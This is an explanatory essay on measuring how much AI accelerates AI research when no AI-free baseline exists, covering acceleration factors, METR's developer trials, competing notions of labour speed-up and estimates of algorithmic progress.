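# Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research when no AI-free baseline remains

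## Why the rate of progress without AI can no longer be observed

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Other accounts of this finding use different baselines. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compared the new pace with that of a year earlier, while *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, by the METR researcher Cotra (2026), compared it with the twelve months before October 2025. Anthropic's staff already worked with AI during all of these baseline periods, so none of them shows how fast the company would have progressed without it.

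The rate of progress without AI matters because AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and help analyse the results. If this speeds up progress, better models arrive sooner and can take over more of the work, and some forecasters expect the effect to compound. Some companies' safety policies also set thresholds for how much AI may speed up research before further precautions apply, and checking whether a lab has reached one requires an estimate of the speed-up.

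The usual number is the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = observed rate of progress ÷ baseline rate of progress

To isolate what AI contributes, the acceleration factor has to compare a lab's rate of progress with its no-AI baseline, the rate it would have had over the same period without AI help in its research. Suppose a lab gains 20 points in a year on some scale of capability. The factor is 2.5 if the lab would have gained 8 points without AI, but only 1.25 if it would have gained 16. The lab can measure the 20-point gain with its own tests, but it can't observe the counterfactual gain, because it did use AI that year.

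### Units of progress

Even the observed rate of progress needs a unit. Some units in use measure what goes into a model, and others measure what the finished model can do.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic progress lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. A new method that matches last year's results with half the compute is a twofold gain, and such gains multiply over time. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR (2026) noted in July that efficiency in the speedrun has by some measures improved 700-fold since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

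Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A lab that trains with three times the compute, using algorithms four times as efficient, has 12 times the effective compute. Cotra similarly treats a model's overall capability as training compute times "compute multipliers", a name Anthropic has sometimes used for algorithmic gains. Because effective compute grows by multiplication, "twice as fast" is easy to misread. If effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, doubling the pace would mean 12-fold growth every six months, which is 144-fold a year rather than 24-fold.

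One measure of results is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fits statistically from many benchmarks, the standard tests for models. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158. People use the slope of the index rather than individual scores, which mean little to a newcomer. If the best score rises 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, the rate of progress on this measure has doubled. METR's published figure for Anthropic comes from comparing slopes on the company's internal version of the index.

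METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, so the leading model's horizon doubled twice in the six months after GPT-5 came out.

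METR points out that both of these measures lag, because a research gain shows up only once a finished model includes it. They also combine the effects of human work, AI work and additional compute, so even a perfectly accurate score would not provide the rate of progress without AI, which is the denominator of the acceleration factor.

### Stand-ins for a year without AI

When researchers cannot observe a counterfactual, they normally look for a close substitute, such as a similar group of people who did not receive the treatment. Here, the obvious candidates are colleagues who do the same job without AI.

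A group like that may still have existed at OpenAI at the start of 2026, when the company's median researcher, ranked by use, made only modest use of coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step programming tasks). By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October the median was $2,400, according to a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Fourfold growth in about two months means use doubled about once a month, which fits the estimate in Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

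Fortune (2026) described the $600 as computing costs, but OpenAI had valued the usage at the prices it charges outside customers, which may differ from what it costs the company to run the models. The dollar figures don't measure how much research the usage produced, but they do show that few people can still be working without AI, especially since OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The agents' running time supports the same conclusion. Before June 2026, all the agents in the research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

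Any researchers who still avoided AI tools would make a poor comparison group. They probably do work for which the tools are less useful, so the gap between them and their colleagues would partly reflect the kind of work. They would also be working in an organisation that AI has already changed. OpenAI reports fewer posts in a main channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and lower attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours. One team stopped holding office hours and spends the time improving its systems. Researchers who avoided AI would benefit from those improvements, and would run experiments on code that other people's agents had written. Comparing them with heavy users would miss any benefit that both groups get from AI.

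A rival lab that built its models without AI would at least partly avoid the contamination, but there does not seem to be one at the frontier. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop with participants from leading companies, government and universities. One of its main findings was that frontier companies already use their best models to help make better ones, often before releasing those models to the public. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code. A lab that avoided AI would probably also have fewer chips and staff than the leaders, and it could still read their published results, including those found with AI.

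Researchers could instead try to compare labs that use AI heavily with labs that use it lightly. They would need usage figures that are comparable across companies, but Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

The remaining comparison is with the same lab at an earlier date, and the doubling at Anthropic is based on this comparison. But AI was already in use during the earlier period. The workshop took place then, and people there confirmed in private conversations that AI use inside the companies was real and widespread. If AI was already adding 10% to the pace in those months, twice that pace would be 2.2 times the pace without AI, assuming nothing else had changed.

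The more serious difficulty is that much else changed too. Labs in 2026 have more compute than they had in 2024, larger staffs and different training methods, any of which could speed up progress without help from AI. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose with the use of agents to a record in August 2026, but notes that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025. Similarly, the best score on Epoch AI's ECI grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The new way of training models is at least as natural an explanation for the faster growth as AI doing the research. An earlier rate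 of progress can be used to build a no-AI baseline only after someone has estimated how that rate would have changed without AI.

### An experiment that lost its control group

A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems by creating the missing AI-free group. Researchers randomly choose which people work without AI, or which tasks are done without it, so on average the two groups differ only in AI use. Chan and colleagues include such trials among the measurements they propose for AI companies, but warn that they take far more effort than surveys. METR has run them outside the companies, with open-source programmers, and in February 2026 it explained why the method was failing.

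In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 to see what newer tools had changed. It collected data from 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial, on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on their own projects. They submitted a description of each task before starting it, and METR then randomly assigned the task to be done with AI allowed or disallowed. The developers recorded how long each task took. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

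| Group | Change in time per task with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results suggest that AI had gone from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up, although both of the newer intervals include zero. METR does not take these results at face value, partly because more developers than before declined to take part in a trial that would have required them to do about half of their work without AI. One developer from the first trial wanted to help with the new one but said, "I really like using AI!" Among those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided any issue that would take 2 hours with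 AI and 20 hours without it.

When developers withhold the tasks that AI would speed up most, the measured average saving falls. In a made-up example, a developer has nine tasks. Eight take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, and the ninth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the ninth task out of the experiment, the total falls from 80 hours to 72, and the measured saving is only 10%. Developers who refuse to join the experiment have the same effect on a larger scale, because those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse. METR therefore regards its estimates as probably a lower bound on the true speed-up for these developers, and as very weak evidence of its size.

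An unpleasant 20 hours is harder to accept at $50 an hour than at $150. METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and that the lower pay probably contributed. The tools and the pay both changed between the two trials, so the trial results alone cannot separate their effects.

Other faults bias the estimate in a less clear direction. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting the time for any single task, because they worked on unrelated things while an agent ran. If a programmer starts an agent on one bug, spends the next hour on another and then checks the first result for five minutes, the first bug took either five minutes or 65, depending on whether the hour counts. Some developers also produced work of a different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of task because they had it, and in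 those cases hours saved are a poor measure of value gained. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to the condition without AI, and one developer finished none of theirs.

METR judged these faults less severe than the selection, and thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers include the most active users of AI. A researcher who uses $2,400 worth of AI in a day surely has more in common with them than with the volunteers who stayed.

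METR is considering several remedies, including shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot withhold. It could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but half the participants would be asked to give up AI entirely, and METR expects more refusals as a result.

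By July 2026 METR had tried a method that didn't need volunteers, comparing agents working alone with humans working alone on the NanoGPT speedrun. It measured the agents' cost by running them and adding up the bill. To estimate the human cost, it interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind past entries. Both methods gave estimates of about 16 hours of labour for each further 1% of speed, or roughly $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR calls highly uncertain. The comparison leaves out people working with agents, which is how most research at the labs now happens. To measure that combination, METR would still want an experiment with and without AI, which it describes as difficult to organise in practice.

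## Which world without AI, and which quantity is compared

Researchers who compare work with and without AI have to decide what the people without it may use and how long they get to adjust. In the second trial by METR (2026), developers gave up AI for some tasks and kept it for others. A lab that had never used AI would be in a very different position, and so would one whose researchers still had the chatbots of 2023. Some published speed-up figures measure how much more productive the staff are, while others measure how much faster the models improve.

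### Which tools the baseline allows

The strictest baseline allows no AI tools at all. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, treats the AI of 2020 as equivalent to none. This makes little difference because the models of 2020 could do very little research work. Other baselines allow the tools of 2022 or 2023. A comparison with the pace of a year ago, like the one Scripps News made about Anthropic, includes last year's models in its baseline.

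A hypothetical lab gains 24 points a year on a capability scale. With the same staff and chips, it would gain 16 points with last year's models, 12.5 with models from 2023 and 12 with no AI. Its acceleration factor is therefore 1.5, 1.9 or 2, depending on the baseline.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran into this problem in 2025 with *AI 2027*, its scenario of how AI might come to automate AI research. A panel on the scenario's website listed AI's speedup of research as 1.05x in December 2024, 1.13x in April 2025 and 1.30x in December 2025. In a public discussion, a reader argued that 1.13x was far too low and the true figure was probably around 2x. While defending the number, one of the forecasters noticed that the panel's baseline probably included AI up to 2023. The baseline in a survey the group had sent to AI researchers seemed to include AI only up to 2022, and the baseline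 in the group's forecasting models seemed to include AI from 2024 as well.

The reader had taken the panel's figures as comparisons with no AI, and expected most other readers to do the same. That reading was natural because a table in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* labels its multiplier "Algorithmic progress speedup from AI vs. humans-only". The forecaster preferred a recent baseline because people can more easily judge a speed-up against tools they remember than against a time before AI. The forecaster also doubted that the misreading was common or important, and hesitated to complicate the website.

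The forecaster was probably right that the choice of baseline had little effect in 2025. If the AI of 2022 and 2023 added little to research, that choice can't explain much of the gap between 1.13x and 2x. But if the baseline is updated each year to allow newer AI, the estimate will leave out more of AI's contribution each time. With a baseline that allowed the models of 2025, it would leave out a good deal.

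### Losing AI and never having had it

Even if everyone agrees on the tools, "without AI" can mean that a lab loses its AI tomorrow or that it never adopted AI. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland reason about automation by comparing imaginary companies that differ in staff, time and compute, and the same method works for these two cases.

Suppose the invented lab has 250 researchers, 24,000 chips for experiments and 20,000 more that run its internal agents. If it lost AI tomorrow, its researchers would have to write and debug code by hand for the first time in a year or two. They would struggle to follow much of the existing code, because agents wrote it for other agents to maintain. The agents' chips would stand idle at first, since the staff could barely keep the current experiments going. Say progress falls to 8 points a year, a third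 below the 12 points the same people would manage if they were in practice and knew the code.

If the lab had never adopted AI, its staff would have kept their skills and written code that people can read. Management would also have spent the money differently, perhaps by renting 4,000 fewer chips, hiring 100 more researchers with the savings, and using the other 16,000 chips for experiments. If the extra staff raised progress by a fifth and the extra experiment compute raised it by a further quarter, the lab would gain 18 points a year (12 × 1.2 × 1.25).

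| World without AI | Progress without AI | Acceleration factor (24 points ÷ progress without AI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab loses AI tomorrow | 8 points a year | 3 |
| Same staff and experiment compute, in practice at working by hand | 12 points a year | 2 |
| The lab never adopted AI and planned accordingly | 18 points a year | 1.33 |

The lab's actual progress is the same in every row, yet AI has either tripled it or added a third.

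With other numbers the gap could be smaller, and some effects act in the opposite direction. A lab that lost AI tomorrow would keep the tools and research results that AI helped to produce, which a lab that never had AI would lack. It would also regain some speed as people relearned old skills and put the idle chips to use. The acceleration factor would therefore be higher if measured over the first month after the loss than over the second year.

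To estimate how much an outage or a sudden ban would set a lab back, one can imagine the lab losing AI tomorrow. But the usual question is whether AI has made progress faster than it would otherwise have been, which requires comparing the lab with how it would be if it had never adopted AI. That version of the lab is much harder to imagine, because years of decisions about hiring and spending would have gone differently.

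Most of the direct evidence, including METR's trials, concerns short interruptions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked what they would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for one month. The median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because a language model had to estimate the salaries and partly because employers, rather than workers, capture most of the value of AI at work. It suggests that a future survey could, with some probability, actually take away people's access for a month. That would make the answers more serious, but they would still concern an interruption too short for companies to respond by hiring new staff or rewriting their code.

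### Labour, work and progress

People also disagree about what has become faster. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about fourfold among its staff. Greenblatt objected that the figure could mean several things, and his post for Redwood Research distinguishes four of them.

| Notion | Question |
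| --- | --- |
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would everyone at the company have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it? |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times larger would the company have to be, with similar people and no AI? |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the work, such as lines of code, did AI do? |

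Multiplying the number of researchers helps less than multiplying their speed by the same factor, because extra people have to coordinate and some research steps must wait for the results of earlier ones. Suppose a lab with 100 researchers would get as much done by growing to 1,000 as by making everyone 2.5 times faster. If AI increases the lab's output by that same amount, the parallel labor acceleration is 10 and the serial labor acceleration is 2.5.

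METR asked both kinds of question in its survey. It asked respondents how long they would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. METR expected larger answers to the question about copies but did not clearly find them. Respondents may not separate the two ideas, even when the questions are worded to distinguish them.

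Companies can measure the share of their code that AI writes, but this is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up their research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and agents now write all the code without supervision, AI's share is 100%, but the researchers do their old work only twice as fast.

All four notions concern labour, which is only one input to progress. Greenblatt guesses that a serial labour acceleration of 4 would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast, because experiment compute would not grow with labour. Overall capability, the quantity that Anthropic's safety threshold refers to, would improve about 1.75 times as fast, because part of the improvement comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt is unsure of the constants behind both conversions, but if they are right, one lab could truthfully report 4x, 2.15x or 1.75x for the same month.

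Even people inside the labs can confuse these quantities. In the AI Futures Project's survey, researchers estimated that AI speeds up algorithmic progress by between about 1.05x and 2x, with 1.2x in the middle. The project's forecaster thought, based on their other answers, that at least two of them had not distinguished faster labour from faster progress. This was one reason the project's own estimate for December 2024 was only 1.05x.

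### Tasks that people do only because AI made them cheap

METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard that isn't very important and would have taken far longer by hand. Suppose the researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI does not help with, and 4 hours on a dashboard that would have taken 100 hours without AI. Without AI, the same week's work would take 136 hours, so the current work acceleration is 136/40, or 3.4.

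The dashboard's value is harder to determine, but the researcher's choices put limits on it. It is presumably worth less than 100 hours of ordinary work, because the researcher did not think it worth that much time before AI, and it should be worth at least 4 hours, because the researcher now prefers it to another 4 hours of ordinary work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, makes a similar argument about code that people would never have written by hand. If AI makes such a task at most 25 times faster and people choose to do it, an hour of the manual work it would have required must be at least 4% as valuable as an hour of the ordinary coding they would otherwise do.

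If the dashboard is worth 5 hours of ordinary work, the researcher produced the equivalent of 41 ordinary hours in a 40-hour week. The serial labor acceleration is about 1.03, compared with a current work acceleration of 3.4. Algorithmic progress speeds up by even less, since experiments still need compute. If the researcher wrote little other code that week, AI's share of the code is close to 100%.

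Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call these "Cadillac tasks" and show that the time saved on them can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. One of the two began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one go. This cut months of work to minutes, but he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him relative to the effort.

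Records of people's sessions with coding agents give even higher numbers, because they leave out everything people do without AI. In the dashboard example, such records would show a 25-fold saving, even though the whole week's work went only 3.4 times as fast. METR (2026) gives this as one reason a tenfold time saving on AI-assisted tasks probably does not mean ten times as much value.

A separate analysis by METR (2026) sets bounds on the gain in value. The lower bound is the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, and the upper bound is the speed-up on the tasks they do now:

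speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks

METR illustrates this with an engineer who divides an 8-hour day between documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. A document takes one hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of (documents × pull requests), so the engineer does best to spend four hours on each, with or without AI. AI raises the day's output from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each.

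The old output took 8 hours and would now take 4.8, a speed-up of 1.67. The new output takes 8 hours and would have taken 24 without AI, a speed-up of 3. The value of the day's work rises from about 1.79 to 4, a factor of 2.24. Greenblatt's "current work acceleration" is 3 here because it is the speed-up on new tasks, while "serial labor acceleration" is 2.24.

The bounds hold only if people spend their time where it is most valuable and know how much AI helps with each task. Someone who builds dashboards for fun violates the first assumption, and someone who overestimates the time saved violates the second. METR's survey results are at least in the expected order, with a median self-reported speed-up of 3x and median gains in value between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question.

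Serial labor acceleration also has a problem, which a reader pointed out in a comment on the Redwood Research post. People who worked faster without AI would not do the same things as people who have AI, because code would still take them a long time compared with other work. In METR's example, an engineer working 2.24 times as fast without AI would produce about 9 documents and 1.8 pull requests a day, while an engineer with AI would produce 4 of each. The two days are equally valuable under METR's formula, but another formula could favour either one. Researchers who estimate their own serial labor acceleration have to compare such days without a formula.

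### What a claim has to state

Someone who claims that AI has sped up research by some factor needs to state at least four things:

- the quantity that has sped up, such as staff productivity, algorithmic progress or overall capability
- the period over which it has done so, and any earlier period used for comparison
- the AI tools that the baseline allows
- what stays fixed when the other tools disappear, including staff, compute and working habits.

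A complete claim about the invented lab would be that its capability score rose twice as fast in 2026 as it would have without AI tools, given the same experiment compute and the same staff, practiced at working by hand. The factor drops to 1.5 if the baseline allows last year's models, and to 1.33 if the lab could have hired and spent differently from the start.

METR (2025) gave forecasters an unusually precise definition of a threefold acceleration. It asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This specifies the quantity and the periods, and the baseline includes whatever AI tools people had in those six years. But the question does not hold compute or staff fixed, so buying chips fast enough could produce the whole acceleration.

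## Extending the trend from before AI assistance

METR's forecasting question takes its baseline from the past, and most attempts at a no-AI baseline start the same way. A forecaster measures the rate of progress in years when AI could do little research, extends that rate to the present and divides the observed rate by it. This requires no experiment and no theory of how research works. But the result measures AI's contribution only if three premises hold:

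1. AI contributed little to research in the earlier period.
2. The earlier rate and the present rate measure the same quantity.
3. Without AI, the earlier rate would have continued.

The three premises are hard to satisfy together. An older baseline period makes the first one safer, but older measurements are worse, and the trend has to hold over more years in which something else could have changed.

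### How much AI help the earlier period contains

According to figures collected in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose later, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

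These shares are a poor measure of how much AI sped up research, but they help show when the speedup began. A lab where AI wrote 3% of the code can't have gained much from AI coding. METR's first trial also suggests little gain at first, since its developers were slower with AI in early 2025. During 2025, AI probably began helping enough to change a lab's overall pace of research.

A baseline from 2018–2022 includes almost no AI assistance. Extending it to 2024 adds two years of chatbots and code completion. Anthropic has used a figure of 35-fold growth a year for this longer period, 2018–2024. If AI sped up progress by 2% in 2023 and 5% in 2024, it raised the average rate over the seven years by only 1%, so a measured acceleration factor of 2 should be 2.02.

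A 2024–25 baseline includes more AI assistance than an earlier one. METR's baseline period for Anthropic ends in October 2025, so it covers most of the first year in which AI's share of the code was climbing. If *AI 2027* was about right that the speed-up grew from 1.05x to 1.30x during 2025, AI raised that year's rate of progress by roughly 17% on average. A lab that doubled its 2025 pace would then be working about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI.

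Errors of this kind always make the acceleration factor too low, but they are fairly small for baseline periods that end before 2026. Errors in the other two premises can be larger, and can make the factor either too high or too low.

### Measurements that start in 2022

Epoch AI's index looks well suited to comparing periods, because it puts old and new models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, then search for the values that best reproduce the scores the models actually got:

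predicted score = S(steepness × (capability − difficulty))

S is a curve that rises from 0% to 100% and passes 50% where the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still get comparable capability estimates, as long as other models were tested on both benchmarks.

Models from before 2023 have so few benchmark scores that the regular index leaves them out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) added an older result for GPT-3.5, which took the series back to March 2022. An earlier Epoch AI analysis accepted some models with as few as three scores and reached December 2021. It stopped there because the two years before that would have added only two models.

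The oldest scores are also very uncertain. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scores 104, with an interval from 82 to 110. That interval is wider than three years of progress at the rate the same analysis estimated for the period.

So the index can't provide a rate for 2018–2022, and it covers less than half of 2018–2024. METR's time horizon reaches back to GPT-2 in 2019, but in the copy of the data that Epoch AI used, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are the only models from before 2023.

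Even after 2022, the early trend depends on a few models, because analysts usually draw it only through models that set a record. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

In Epoch AI's extended analysis, only six of the 17 record-holders came out before April 2024, when the trend bends upwards. Four of those six appeared between December 2021 and March 2022. The early slope of 8.3 points a year is roughly the slope of a line from that cluster to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

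The slope changes if the series starts later. With data from September 2026 and no models from before 2023, Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Even this figure averages two very different years:

| Record-holder | Release | Score | Gain since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
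| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 11.1 |

Scores were flat in the first of these years, so using it as the baseline would make later progress look like an enormous acceleration. Using the second would show much less acceleration, because non-reasoning models gained 11 points that year, not far below the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for reasoning models. Some of the flatness may be measurement error, since GPT-4's score could plausibly lie anywhere between 121 and 130.

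Time horizons are also hard to measure at the upper end. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated a horizon of around 40 hours for Claude Mythos. The longest task in METR's test takes 30 hours, so Todd had to infer the figure from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. METR also changed its tasks in January 2026, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones.

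An index also may not measure the same thing in both periods. Ho and colleagues (2025) warn that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also found that labs specialise. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. If a lab moves its effort towards the skills that the benchmarks test, its score will rise faster even if its research is no more productive than before.

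### How fast algorithms improved before 2023

Since capability scores don't reach back far enough, a forecaster could use algorithmic progress instead, which researchers have estimated back to 2012. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provided the standard figure for several years. It uses results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, all measured on how well they predict text.

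"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" fits an equation in which prediction error falls as a model gets larger and trains on more data. The equation treats models from later years as if they were larger and trained on more data than they really were, and the size of this adjustment measures algorithmic progress. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

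The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out fine-tuning and techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step. A lab in 2026 makes many of its gains in ways that the older figure excludes, so dividing the lab's gains by that figure would violate the second premise.

Later work has questioned the figure even for pre-training. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this gain by undoing a small modern model's improvements one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave a gain of less than 10-fold. From other published work, they estimated that the untested ones gave less than another 10-fold, which puts the total at less than 100-fold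 at small scale.

Most of the missing gain appears only when models get larger. The biggest single change was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap was about 77 times for the amounts of compute in use in 2017.

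Suppose a lab adopts the transformer and discovers nothing more, but trains with more compute every year. Its algorithmic advantage over an LSTM grows from 8-fold to 29-fold to 77-fold, even though it has made no algorithmic progress since its first transformer. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of discoveries may have come from one old discovery becoming more valuable as compute grew.

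Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that the 2024 estimate counts some gains from compute as efficiency gains, because compute and efficiency rose together. Correcting for this might cut the total gain by a factor of ten.

The newest estimate is much faster. Ho and colleagues (2025) assumed that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, plus a term for the quality of the algorithms:

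capability = k × log(compute) + algorithm quality

To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They had enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. After subtracting the effect of compute, they found that algorithm quality at the frontier of capability rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. It fell ninefold a year when they used the models with the best algorithms rather than the highest capability.

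Chan, Winter and colleagues take their software doubling time of about 4.5 months from this work and use it to calculate how quickly fully automated research might accelerate.

A made-up lab shows what is at stake. Its algorithmic efficiency now doubles every three months, which is 16-fold a year. Its acceleration factor is the earlier doubling time divided by three months. (At 8.4 months per doubling, a 22,000-fold gain takes about ten years, so the table spreads the two revised totals over ten years.)

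| Estimate of the earlier pace | Gain per year | Doubling time | The lab's acceleration factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 2.8 |
| The same, after Whitfill's correction | about 2.2× | about 11 months | about 3.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at small scale | 1.6× at most | 18 months or more | 6 or more |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | 6× | about 4.6 months | 1.5 |
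| Ho and colleagues (2025), best algorithms | 9× | 3.8 months | 1.3 |

The small-scale figure is the least relevant to a frontier lab, which trains at very large scale. But the other figures still range from 1.3 to 3.6, even for a lab whose present rate is known exactly.

There is more uncertainty than the central estimates show. With k estimated from the Llama 2 family alone, the 2025 method gives a fourfold gain a year, and the lab's factor is 2. With k estimated from Llama 3.1, the gain is 20-fold and the factor is 0.9, which would mean the lab has slowed down. Ho and colleagues (2025) were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is from no improvement to a 50-fold gain a year.

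Some of the gap between 8.4 and 4.5 months may be a real speed-up, not just a better measurement of the pace before 2023. The 2025 method scores models on benchmarks, so it can capture improvements made after pre-training, and the scores include models as recent as GPT-5. If so, a forecaster who used 4.5 months as the pace before AI assistance would be including part of the later acceleration in the baseline.

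### The trend that bent in 2024

The third premise concerns what the earlier trend would have done without AI. Epoch AI's April 2026 study provides the best evidence on whether such trends hold. It looked at four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code and get five attempts to submit a working program.

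The logarithm matters because time horizons grow by multiplication. On a logarithmic scale, a constant doubling time becomes a straight line, just as a constant yearly gain in points is a straight line on the index.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Rate of progress it implies |
| --- | --- |
| Straight line | constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
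| Line with at most one bend | constant, then possibly a different constant |
| Line with a logarithmic term | rising, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | rising by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | rising, at a pace that depends on the exponent |
| Exponential | rising ever faster |
| Hyperbola | rising without limit as a particular date approaches |

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. For the capabilities index, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error in predicting later scores. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

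The researchers ran the comparison on record-holders, on the main numbered releases from three large labs, and on two versions of the data with a value for every day. One of the daily versions guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. They also removed individual points or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would then fit best.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across these three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their line was two to three times as steep as the line for non-reasoning models. But on any single measure, several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

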